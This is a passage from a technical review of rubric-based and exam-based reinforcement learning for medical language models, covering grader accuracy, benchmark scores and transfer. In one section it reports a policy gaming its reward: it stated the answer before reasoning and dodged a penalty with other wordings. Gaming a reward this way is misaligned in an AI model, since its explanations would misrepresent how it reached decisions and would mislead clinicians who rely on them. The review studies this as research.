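The policy learns nothing from a tied group, but GRPO can exaggerate a small difference in a nearly tied one. If 15 of 16 answers score the same and one scores higher, dividing by the group's spread gives the higher answer a standardised score of 3.9, whether its lead is 5 points or a hundredth of a point. One mistaken mark can create that lead, and training will then reinforce the answer as strongly as if it were far better than the rest.

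Wang and colleagues train on a question only if the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in its group of answers exceeds a threshold. This filters out some noise, but also any real differences that are too small to pass. They also raise the sampling temperature between stages of training, which makes the policy's answers more varied.

A further filter, applied before training, removes criteria that the policy already meets most of the time. In one test, the base model answered each of 2,082 questions eight times, and the mildest version of the filter cut the criteria from 25,020 to 14,411. A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every reward, so removing it saves computation without changing the current updates. But if the policy already names the danger signs in every answer and the developer drops that criterion, the policy may later stop naming them, because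 the reward no longer penalizes leaving them out.

*ConRub-Med* uses pairwise comparisons only when answers tie exactly. Software splits the eight tied answers at random into four pairs. The judge sees the criteria but may also consider clear medical errors that they don't cover. If the same answer wins in both presentation orders, it gets +1 in place of a standardised score and the other gets −1. Otherwise, both answers get zero.

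In the main training run, all the answers in 847 of 15,456 groups received exactly the same reward. These ties became more common as the policy improved, rising from 2.8% of groups in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. About four in five ties were at or near the maximum reward of 1, where answers already meet essentially all of the rubric's criteria, even if they still differ in quality.

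The pairwise judge, Qwen3-32B, gave a consistent preference in only 120 of 3,388 pairs. It rated 2,923 pairs equal, and in 314 its verdict changed with the order of the answers. Only 90 of the tied groups ended up with any signal. A stronger judge, GPT-5.1, found a preference in 31% of tied groups in a similar run, compared with 11% for Qwen3-32B. The weaker judge therefore probably missed differences between many of the answers it rated equal.

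In one tie, the criterion marks missed a wrong dose rate. The question asked for a radiation dose rate, and one criterion required the value 2.14 millirem per hour. One answer gave that value, while the other calculated 2.136, mislabelled it as a rate per second and multiplied by 3,600 to reach 7,690 per hour. The grader marked all seven criteria correct for both answers. The pairwise comparison separated them, but three-state scoring could not, because it can penalise an error only if the grader detects it.

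Adding up many criteria also brings scores closer together, because strengths on some offset weaknesses on others. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, measured this on HealthBench by sampling 16 answers per question. The variance among answers to the same question averaged 0.10 for the combined reward and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the five axes scored separately. They argue that the smaller spread weakens the training signal, so they train on one axis at a time.

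The argument is weaker than it looks, because the version of GRPO they describe divides by the group's standard deviation, which would restore the gaps if combining the axes only shrank them all in proportion. Their other reason is more convincing. A policy trained on accuracy alone can't make up for false statements by being more complete.

### How accurate the graders are

All these formulas assume that the marks are right. Before any training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested several graders on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 1,000 medical questions. They compared each mark with the majority vote of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

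| Grader | Agrees with the panel | Credits a criterion the panel rejects | Rejects a criterion the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Each row adds up to about 100%, so the errors are shares of all the marks, and the share of unmet criteria that a grader wrongly credits is higher. Elsewhere in the study, the same Qwen2.5 model met roughly 30% of its criteria. If that also held here, Qwen3-30B-A3B credited about half of the criteria that the panel rejected, and marking every criterion "not met" would have agreed with the panel more often than the grader did. Wang and colleagues trained their main models with a grader from the same family, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, although the two studies may not have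 used the same version.

Even a good grader makes enough errors to affect the total score. If errors were independent, GPT-OSS-120B would match the panel on every criterion of a 12-criterion rubric 37% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge Gunjal and colleagues used, would do so 11% of the time. Errors probably cluster on difficult answers, so the graders would get more rubrics entirely right than this suggests, but make more mistakes on the rest.

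Each model on the panel matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of medical criteria. The models agreed less with medical experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with experts on about 3,200 marks from 100 questions using macro-F1, which scores a grader separately on "met" and "not met" marks, counting both false alarms and misses, and averages the two results. The models scored 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100, which is not a percentage of agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this similar to the agreement between physicians on HealthBench.

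By the same measure, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, matching the panel, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The large gap between these two graders in the table is therefore much smaller when they are compared with experts. Part of the panel's internal agreement may come from habits that language models share. The expert test used different questions and rubrics, and answers from older models, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

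Wang and colleagues also checked GPT-OSS-120B against a physician. The two agreed on 79.6% of 681 marks from 60 cases, with a kappa of 0.58. The researchers had picked cases on which several model graders disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested only criteria with positive weights, so their figures don't cover penalties. For a penalty, a grader has to mark a good answer "not met". Penalties also provide much of a rubric's protection against unsafe advice.

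If a grading error changes the reward of every answer in a group by the same amount, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group's average reward, though the policy then learns nothing from that criterion. Errors that depend on how an answer is worded remain after the subtraction, and the policy can learn to use wording that gets undeserved credit.

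## What the training runs gained

Training on rubrics has raised HealthBench scores by much more than chance could explain, especially for small models. Three teams trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and raised its HealthBench-Hard score from between 5 and 7 out of 100 to between 23 and 39. It is harder to tell which training choices produced the gains, because the teams used different questions, rubrics and graders, and few repeated a training run.

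### How the runs differed

Wang and colleagues trained their policy on existing collections of medical consultations. For each consultation, software looked up similar HealthBench conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 used their physician-written criteria as examples when it wrote a new rubric. The team excluded the HealthBench-Hard conversations from this process and tested the policy on them. Its score rose from 7.0 to 27.5 with 2,082 consultations, to 33.6 with about 8,000 and to 37.3 with 28,000, but its communication quality score fell.

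Lyu and colleagues raised the small model's score from 5.2 to 22.9 by training it on the 7,034 questions whose rubrics physicians had revised. When GPT-5.1 instead wrote the rubrics for the same questions from the 119 principles, the score was 24.4, and adding 16,872 questions raised it to 27.2. Training the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on the full set of questions raised its score from 15.0 to 33.4.

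In *ConRub-Med*, models write all the criteria. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria per question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then discards faulty criteria and groups those with the same meaning, and a group is kept only if all three models contributed to it. Training on 5,166 questions, 70% of them from Gunjal and colleagues' medical set, raised the score from 6.3 to 39.0.

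Baichuan's models are larger and went through many more kinds of training. For *Baichuan-M2*, the developers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base first on medical texts, then to imitate 2 million example answers (about a fifth of them medical), and finally through three stages of reinforcement learning. For *Baichuan-M3*, a 235-billion-parameter model, they trained separate specialist models for consultations and health advice, then trained one model to combine their skills.

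The rubrics for M3's health advice also change during training. Some criteria are based only on the question, and others on faults in the model's earlier answers. Experts check each proposed addition. The developers activate a criterion only when many answers violate it, and retire it when almost none do.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, avoid running a large grader throughout training. A language model first scores sample answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as the accuracy of medication doses. For each quality, a separate reward model then learns to rank the best answer above a middling one and the middling one above the worst. It represents each answer as a point and each quality as a direction, and training moves better answers further along that direction and closer to it. During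 reinforcement learning, this model scores new answers directly. That should take less computation than checking every criterion, but developers can no longer see which criterion an answer failed.

The table gathers the main runs. "Hard" means HealthBench-Hard, and an arrow separates the scores before and after training.

| Run | Starting model | Training questions | Source of rubrics | Training grader | Test grader | Score |
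|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 3,500 | Physicians | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 34.8 on 1,000 held-out conversations |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 3,500 | o3-mini, with reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 35.9 on the same 1,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2,082 | DeepSeek-R1, with physicians' criteria as examples | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-4.1 | Hard: 7.0 → 27.5 |
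| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 28,000 | As above | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-4.1 | Hard: 7.0 → 37.3 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7,034 | GPT-5.1, revised by physicians | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | Hard: 5.2 → 22.9 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23,906 | GPT-5.1, from principles | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | Hard: 15.0 → 33.4 |
| *ConRub-Med* | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5,166 | Agreement of three models | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | Hard: 6.3 → 39.0 |
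| *Baichuan-M2* | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | Open-ended questions and simulated consultations | Generator trained on expert-approved examples | A language model | A language model | Hard: 34.7; all of HealthBench: 60.1 |
| *Baichuan-M3* | 235-billion-parameter model | Health questions and simulated consultations | Models, with expert checks | A language model | A language model | Hard: 44.4; all of HealthBench: 65.1 |
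| Jin and colleagues | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | Model-written questions | A language model | Separate reward model | A language model | Hard: 44.7; all of HealthBench: 62.7 |

Baichuan's scores reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much the rubrics contributed. *Baichuan-M3* does compare versions of the model trained with and without a penalty for false or unsupported claims. The penalty lowered the model's rubric score on HealthBench from 66.2 to 65.1, but it also cut the share of claims that a fact-checking system refuted from 4.68% to 2.45%.

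### Changing one ingredient at a time

*ConRub-Med* separates the effects of the parts of its method more carefully than most papers do. In the table below, all the trained versions use the same questions, and each of the last two rows adds one change to the row above. IFEval is a general test of whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Version | HealthBench-Hard | IFEval |
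|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.3 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from a single model (three runs) | 23.6 to 26.0 | 80.6 to 82.8 |
| Criteria on which three models agree | 32.7 | 45.3 |
| Separate marks for missing and wrong content | 36.4 | 44.4 |
| Pairwise comparisons to break ties | 39.0 | 74.7 |

Criteria from any one of the three models produced more than half of the final gain on HealthBench-Hard. The gains from the later steps are less certain. The pairwise comparisons affected updates for only 0.6% of the groups of answers, yet the IFEval score rose by 30 points. More likely, the score rose because two training runs with almost identical settings can produce models that behave quite differently. The team trained each version only once, so the results can't confirm this. If chance can change the IFEval score that much, the last two gains on HealthBench-Hard, 3.7 and 2.6 points, may not be repeatable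 either.

*ConRub-Med* also beats a baseline that combines GRPO with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This comparison is of limited use because adding the preference method seems to have done serious harm. The baseline scored 17.5, about half as much as the version that did nothing about ties.

The small models outscored some of the models that wrote their rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.6 on HealthBench-Hard, while the policy trained on its rubrics scored 24.0. The policy probably learned to include the kinds of content that rubrics reward, which Claude can list but often leaves out of its own answers. It can't have gained more medical knowledge than Claude, and it still scored far below Claude on difficult exam questions.

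Training on medical rubrics can also raise scores outside medicine. After training on unrevised medical rubrics, Lyu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model rose from 13.2 to 50.5 on a creative-writing test scored by a model. Rubric training seems to change how a model answers in general, or at least how highly a model judge scores its answers.

A better training grader helped, but even a weak one produced some gain. Wang and colleagues varied the training grader and kept GPT-OSS-120B as the test grader. When the 4-billion-parameter model graded its own answers during training, its score rose from 7.2 to 13.6. It reached 17.9 with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the training grader and 17.2 with GPT-OSS-20B, which is from a different model family. They take this as evidence that the policy wasn't merely learning one grader's preferences. That inference is reasonable, but the policy could still have learned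 preferences that all the graders share.

More questions also seem to help. Lyu and colleagues trained on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 questions with the same total computation, so smaller sets were repeated more often. Scores rose with every increase in the number of questions, most steeply up to 5,000. However, their main runs typically stopped improving within 20 updates. If each update used one batch of 64 questions, a run would have used only about 1,300 questions by then, so it's unclear how having nearly 24,000 could have helped.

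Wang and colleagues found that training on only the 701 hardest consultations lowered the score from 20.2 to 14.5. That run also had about a third as many updates, which may explain part of the drop.

### Physicians' rubrics against models' rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested most directly whether physicians need to write the rubric criteria. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different training signals on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and held back 1,000 others for testing.

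| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rating, with a model-written rubric | 32.0 |
| Rating, with the physicians' HealthBench rubric | 34.8 |
| Rating, with a rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9 |

In the last three rows, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating, so the experiment doesn't test criterion-by-criterion grading. Physicians' rubrics did no better than the rubrics o3-mini wrote from reference answers, even though the test criteria came from the same group of physicians, which should have given their rubrics an advantage.

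The difference of 1.1 points is too small to show that either source is better. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 1,000 questions has a standard error of about one point, and training adds more variation. Gunjal and colleagues also report a score of 37.2 for what appears to be the same setup as the run that scored 35.9.

The weakest rubric method scored 32.0 and ratings with a reference answer scored 31.7, a difference well within chance, although the paper claims that the rubric method "significantly surpasses" those ratings. Giving the judge either a rubric or a reference answer adds about 8 points over a rating with neither, and giving it a rubric written from the reference answer adds 12. A developer who already has good reference answers therefore gains about 4 points from turning them into rubrics.

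When models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the choice of model made only a modest difference. Gunjal and colleagues tried six models, and the resulting policies scored between 31.1 and 34.2. The policy trained on GPT-4o's rubrics scored highest, only 0.6 points below the one trained on physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model about the size of the policy, produced a policy that scored 31.9.

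Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubrics that o3-mini had written using reference answers. Using only the essential criteria lowered the average HealthBench score from 37.2 to 34.9. Removing the importance labels from the criteria raised it to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. The researchers suspect that models write weak pitfall criteria, because it takes clinical experience to foresee the mistakes that matter. A judge that gives one overall rating may also weight the criteria appropriately without labels. A change in a few dangerous answers could easily have little effect on the average.

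Lyu and colleagues tested what physicians add when they revise a model's drafts. The revisions raised the score from 46.9 to 51.0 on all of HealthBench and from 21.2 to 22.9 on HealthBench-Hard. On LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test, the reasoning score rose from 39.2 to 46.1, but the score for safety and ethics fell from 85.3 to 81.7. Both versions still scored well above the untrained model's 66.1 for safety and ethics. The drop from 85.3 to 81.7 is evidence against Lyu and colleagues' claim that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

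Physicians' criteria also seem useful as examples for a model writing rubrics. With GPT-OSS-120B as the test grader, Wang and colleagues reached a score of 17.9 when the rubric writer could see related HealthBench criteria, and 10.7 when a single model wrote rubrics without them. The rubrics written without examples were more repetitive from case to case. Some of the advantage may come from the examples being similar to the test, since both are part of HealthBench.

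The main evidence that rubrics can be written without physicians is *ConRub-Med*, whose policy has the highest HealthBench-Hard score of the small models here, although the models that wrote its rubrics were given reference answers where these were available. Two medical experts assessed the criteria for 17 questions without knowing which system had produced them. They rated 99.3% of the criteria on which three models agreed as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. A set of relevant criteria can still omit something important, and requiring all three models to agree makes that more likely because it excludes good criteria that only one model produced.

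These experiments suggest that physicians' knowledge is useful in some form, whether as reference answers, examples or corrections, but they don't support paying physicians to write every training criterion from scratch.

### Imitation against reinforcement

A simpler way to use rubrics is to have a strong model write answers that meet them, then train the policy to imitate those answers. Lyu and colleagues tried this in a pilot study, splitting HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 held-out questions. For each training question, they gave GPT-5.1 the rubric, a draft and a clinician's ideal answer, and had it write three new answers. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the resulting 9,000 examples for two passes.

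The policy's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, mostly during the first pass. Its score on the held-out questions fluctuated without lasting improvement. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the policy memorised the rubrics.

Imitation makes the exact words of each example more likely. It includes no worse answers for comparison, so the training gives no signal about whether an example was good because of its list of danger signs or its opening sentence. Reinforcement learning compares better answers with worse ones. Over thousands of questions, the effects of incidental phrases tend to cancel out, while features that regularly raise the score become more common and can improve answers to new questions. Reinforcement learning also trains the policy on answers it can already write, whereas GPT-5.1's examples may depend on facts that a small model hasn't learned.

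The pilot alone doesn't prove this explanation, because Lyu and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning on the same 3,000 questions. Gunjal and colleagues provide a closer comparison. On their 3,500 HealthBench questions, imitating expert answers led to a score of 20.4, lower than any of the reinforcement learning methods. Even reinforcement learning from ratings made without a rubric or reference answer scored 23.9. This favours reinforcement learning in general, although that training also used far more computation.

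Rubric training led to high-scoring answers that the original model rarely or never produced, even with many attempts, so it did more than make the model's occasional good answers more common. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 answers per question from the model before and after training. The best of the 40 typically scored about 0.65 before training and above 0.85 afterwards.

A model can improve its answers without any training if it has a rubric. Lyu and colleagues built a tool that writes a rubric from their principles, which the model then uses to revise its answer. HealthBench-Hard scores rose for several models, then levelled off after a few rounds. These models could already write some of the missing content when given a rubric that listed it, and reinforcement learning may partly teach the policy to include it without a rubric.

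Developers still use imitation to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The Baichuan-M2 team warn that starting with reinforcement learning can make training slow or unstable if the model lacks basic skills. Jin and colleagues also begin by training the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer to each question.

### Which scores can be compared

A run's gain over its own starting model is usually a fair comparison, because the test and grader stay the same. Comparisons between papers are riskier. Gunjal and colleagues' score of 35.9 comes from 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, while Wang and colleagues' similar score of 37.3 comes from the 1,000 hardest. The choice of subset can greatly affect the score. Before any rubric training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 40.6 on all of HealthBench and 5.2 on the hard subset, according to Lyu and colleagues.

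The choice of test grader can change the size of a gain as well as the final score. Wang and colleagues' policy trained on 2,082 consultations scored 27.5 with GPT-4.1 as the grader. In a later experiment with the same number of consultations, the policy scored 20.2 with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The two graders gave the untrained model almost the same score, 7.0 and 7.2, so the gain was about 20 points with GPT-4.1 and 13 with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the difference may come from the training runs, which may not have been identical. The policy trained on 8,000 consultations scored 33.6 with GPT-4.1 and 25.9 to 27.3 with GPT-OSS-120B.

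Results vary even when papers nominally use the same model, subset and grader. The three teams that started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct measured it at 5.2, 6.3 and 7.0. GPT-4.1 scored 13.2 in Wang and colleagues' test and 16.0 in Lyu and colleagues'. Differences of two or three points between papers therefore mean little. However, *Baichuan-M2* reports 34.7 for its model on HealthBench-Hard, and Wang and colleagues got nearly the same score, 34.5.

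*ConRub-Med* reports a score of 39.0 after training on 5,166 questions, compared with 37.3 for Wang and colleagues, who used 28,000. Its margin of error, about one point, comes from testing the same trained model three times, so it doesn't include the variation between training runs, which could be much larger. The two teams also used different training graders and different models to write the rubrics, so the comparison can't show that the *ConRub-Med* method makes better use of each question.

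Jin and colleagues' result needs particular caution. They report an 85% improvement on HealthBench-Hard, to 44.7, which implies a starting score of about 24. Lyu and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B at 12.0. If both teams tested the same model, their scores for it differ by a factor of two before any rubric training. Jin and colleagues' testing method might then explain much of their model's apparent parity with the far larger Baichuan-M3.

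These problems cast serious doubt on the ranking of the methods, but not on the largest gains. Those gains, of 17 to 33 points, are much bigger than the differences between papers, and three teams found gains in that range with the same small model.

### What large developers have disclosed

Baichuan has described in some detail how its experts helped prepare the training rubrics for M2 and M3. Researchers at Ant Group have published two methods, one by Lyu and colleagues that relies on physicians' revisions and another, *ConRub-Med*, that relies on agreement between models. Both papers describe research models, so they don't show how Ant Group trains its products.

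OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 46.2 on HealthBench-Hard, higher than any model in the table above, but the score isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI used physicians' rubrics for training as well as testing. A model could also do well because of its size, its general training or other feedback from physicians. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.5 in Lyu and colleagues' test and 16.0 in *ConRub-Med*. These scores don't establish whether Google trained it with such rubrics either. RubricsTree, from a team led from Google, shows that Google researchers have worked with experts on health criteria, but not that Google trained Gemini with those criteria.

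Large developers have used written criteria to train models for other purposes, including OpenAI with Rule Based Rewards and Anthropic with Constitutional AI. Lyu and colleagues also cite Kimi K2, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an example of rubric-based training. Commercial chatbots therefore plausibly learn from health rubrics as well, but the measured gains from physicians' criteria come from the smaller, openly described runs.

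## Exam-question rewards compared with rubric rewards

The simplest exam-question reward depends only on the letter of the model's answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, used it to train a medical model called AlphaMed. The model reads a question and its options, writes out its reasoning and ends with one letter in a box. The reward is 1 if the letter matches the answer key and 0 if the letter is wrong or the software can't find it.

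With this reward, the standardised scores in GRPO depend only on how many answers in the group are right. If a share *p* is right, each right answer gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each wrong one gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). AlphaMed's training used eight answers per question. If two are right, each gets +1.73 and the other six get −0.58 each. If only one is right, it gets +2.65.

A policy that guesses at random among four options has about a 90% chance of picking the right letter at least once in eight attempts. Training then reinforces every token of the lucky answer, including the reasoning before the letter. Over thousands of questions, this effect should average out for reasoning unrelated to the letter, but it will not for flawed reasoning that often leads to the right letter. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues call such flawed reasoning "spurious reasoning".

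### A rubric with one criterion

An answer key is a rubric with one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues calculate the reward by dividing the weight an answer earns by the total weight, so a single criterion of weight *w* gives a reward of *w*/*w* = 1 if the answer matches the key and 0/*w* = 0 if it doesn't.

Adding criteria to a rubric reduces the share of the reward that depends on the correct answer. A made-up rubric with three essential criteria, four important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall has a total weight of 7.3 under Gunjal and colleagues' respective weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. If the correct diagnosis is one of the essential criteria, it is worth about 14% of the reward, compared with 100% for an exam question. A policy trained on this rubric can gain far more from the other nine criteria combined than from getting the diagnosis right.

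The exam reward has the opposite problem, because it scores only the chosen answer. An exam writer could turn the case of the feverish child into a question by supplying the missing facts and asking for the best next step. A policy that chose "take the child to hospital" would get the full reward even if its reasoning included an unsafe dose of medicine, its tone frightened the parent, or it failed to explain which signs to watch for on the way.

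### Models trained on exam questions

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, thought that answer options made guessing too easy. They collected 192,000 exam questions, discarded the easy and ambiguous ones, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rest as open questions with one correct answer each, which left 40,000. Because doctors often have several names for the same condition, GPT-4o also judged whether each answer matched the answer key. In a manual check, its judgments were correct about 95% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for exact text matching.

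GPT-4o then worked through half of the questions, revising its reasoning until it reached the right answer, and the policy learned to imitate the results. The policy then trained on the other half with proximal policy optimization, receiving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for an answer without prior reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 58.4 on five exam tests before training, 63.0 after imitation and 66.6 after reinforcement learning.

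Training a model to imitate only the correct options, with no reasoning, slightly lowered its average score, to 58.2, although Chen and colleagues describe the result as a minimal improvement. Reinforcement learning added more when the policy wrote longer reasoning, with a gain of 3.6 points at about 700 tokens per answer and 1.1 points at about 80.

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) skipped the imitation stage and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without instruction training, on 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US licensing exams. A correct letter earned 1, a wrong letter 0, and an answer in the wrong format −1. The trained model did about as well on new MedQA questions as a version trained to imitate the correct letters, and scored about 8 points higher on 818 health questions from another test. The imitation version could only output a letter, so part of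 the advantage may come simply from writing out reasoning.

The policy also learned shortcuts. The researchers wanted it to reason in a marked section before answering, but partway through training it began to open that section with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C" and explain the choice afterwards. When they penalised this, it switched to other wordings that revealed the answer early. Later it moved its reasoning in front of the marked section. By the end of training it had mostly returned to the intended layout, although some answers still used a shortcut. A penalty for wrong answer letters made the policy reveal its answer early more often and slightly lowered accuracy.

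Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the policy still had to choose the right letter to earn the reward. The reward didn't require the policy to reason before deciding, so a clinician might mistake an explanation written after the decision for the basis of the answer.

The reasoning can also contain bad advice. In one published example, a man with asthma has acute chest pain. The policy's reasoning recommends beta-blockers, which can narrow the airways in people with asthma, then rejects every option except clopidogrel, a drug that prevents clots. If clopidogrel is the answer marked correct, as seems likely, the remark about beta-blockers does not affect the reward.

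AlphaMed and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results are easier to compare. Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed on 19,178 multiple-choice questions, without an imitation stage or a model to judge the answers. MedMCQA, in the table below, contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA contains questions about the findings of research papers.

| Test | Before training | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | AlphaMed (8B) |
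|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| MedMCQA | 56.2 | 60.4 | 64.5 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 58.7 | 63.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA, medical questions | 42.7 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0 | 16.8 | 22.1 |

AlphaMed, which was trained with the letter reward, scored higher than HuatuoGPT-o1 on all six tests, even though that reward allowed guessing. However, AlphaMed was trained on questions in the same format as the tests, while HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained mostly on open questions.

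Liu and colleagues doubt that these tests measure reasoning well. They trained one model only on questions that the starting model had answered correctly in all five attempts, and it still beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the tests. A model can learn little new medicine from such questions, so some of the gain probably came from elsewhere.

One possible source is the answer format. In the same trial attempts, the starting model got about 41% of the MedQA training questions right, well below its reported 59% on the test questions. Some of the failures may have been answers that the software couldn't read, and a policy trained with the letter reward would quickly learn to avoid those.

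Other developers extended exam rewards to medical images. *MedVLThinker* (2025) examines whether the gains in reasoning carry over to questions that include images. For *Lingshu* (2025), developers assembled 100,000 examples. They reworded some multiple-choice questions so that the model had to supply a word or phrase, and they limited yes-or-no questions to 5% of the set.

Rubric training also uses exam questions. Gunjal and colleagues' medical set draws partly on a collection from the HuatuoGPT-o1 project, and *ConRub-Med* reuses many questions from the Gunjal set.

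### How far the skills transfer

*ConRub-Med* provides the best evidence here on transfer because it reports exam and rubric scores for the same models. The table shows HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and two Qwen3 models before and after rubric training. HealthBench-Hard is the only medical test in the table that uses rubrics. The next five tests are medical exams, and the last three measure general abilities.

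| Test | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 4B model before | 4B model after | 32B model before | 32B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 0.00 | 6.30 | 38.98 | 9.46 | 33.17 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.53 | 16.57 | 16.98 | 22.41 | 17.55 |
| DiagnosisArena | 39.40 | 40.70 | 44.20 | 48.60 | 47.20 |
| MedMCQA | 62.97 | 57.52 | 59.12 | 69.04 | 68.59 |
| PubMedQA | 74.20 | 76.40 | 71.80 | 71.60 | 74.40 |
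| MMLU, medical subjects | 74.36 | 78.36 | 79.49 | 85.22 | 86.08 |
| WritingBench | 47.70 | 82.55 | 88.75 | 74.49 | 79.32 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 20.71 | 41.98 | 59.39 | 56.26 | 61.11 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 55.45 | 87.25 | 74.68 | 87.25 | 87.99 |

HuatuoGPT-o1-7B chooses the right option on 63% of MedMCQA questions, more than the trained 4B model, but its advice earns zero overall under the physician-written rubrics of HealthBench-Hard. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model from Google, also scores zero. HuatuoGPT's zero doesn't show that exam training made its advice worse, because its starting model probably scored zero too. That model was probably Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which developers used for the Chinese version and which Wang and colleagues list at zero. Published scores appear to have a floor at zero, so exam training could have raised or lowered the score below that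 floor without changing the published result.

Stronger models show a similar gap. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are less than a point apart on MedMCQA, at 80.6 and 79.8, but score 37.7 and 10.6 on HealthBench-Hard.

Rubric training barely changed medical exam scores. The 4B model gained 1.6 points on MedMCQA, but this could be due to chance, since the test has roughly 4,000 questions and each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Across the five medical exams, the average rose by 0.4 points for the 4B model and fell by 0.6 for the 32B model. *ConRub-Med* reports that the 4B model's medical average rose from 46.0 to 51.8, but 94% of that rise came from HealthBench-Hard. This supports the earlier suggestion that the policy learned mainly what to include in an answer.

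The 32B model's 4.9-point drop on MedXpertQA is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, although it comes from a single training run. It is the clearest sign in the table that rubric training can reduce a model's exam ability.

Science questions are an exception. The 4B model gained 17 points on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Gunjal and colleagues, who apparently trained their model on science questions, also found that rubric rewards raised scores on this test, by up to 7% relative to ratings without rubrics. Rubrics for science questions often reward correct working and results, so they may teach skills that a multiple-choice test can measure. The *ConRub-Med* questions also include some physics, such as the radiation calculation described earlier.

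None of these results isolates the effect of the reward. *ConRub-Med* has no run with a multiple-choice reward, and Liu and colleagues didn't test AlphaMed on open-ended advice. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with answer keys and the other with rubrics, and measure both exam accuracy and rubric scores for each. The reworded HuatuoGPT-o1 questions would suit this experiment because each has a definite answer and could also have a rubric.

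### Losses on other abilities

The 4B model's largest loss was 12.6 points on IFEval, even though 5% of its training questions came from an instruction-following collection. Medical rubrics seldom include requirements such as word limits, so an answer that ignores one may lose no reward. If that explains the drop, adding rubric criteria for the user's explicit instructions might prevent much of it.

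The *ConRub-Med* version without pairwise tie-breaking scored even lower on IFEval, by 15 to 31 points at four checkpoints late in training. The paper presents this as evidence of a sustained effect, but all four checkpoints come from the same two runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

On PubMedQA, the 4B model lost 4.6 points. Judging by the scores, the test appears to have only 500 questions, so a drop of that size in one run could be chance. But all seven trained versions of the model scored lower than the untrained one, with scores between 60.0 and 72.6, so the loss is probably real for this model.

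The 32B model improved slightly on both IFEval and PubMedQA after training on the same questions, so rubric training doesn't always damage these abilities. Larger models may be less vulnerable. Exam training may also damage instruction following, since HuatuoGPT-o1-7B has a low IFEval score, but *ConRub-Med* doesn't give a score for the model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B was trained from.

### Combining the two rewards

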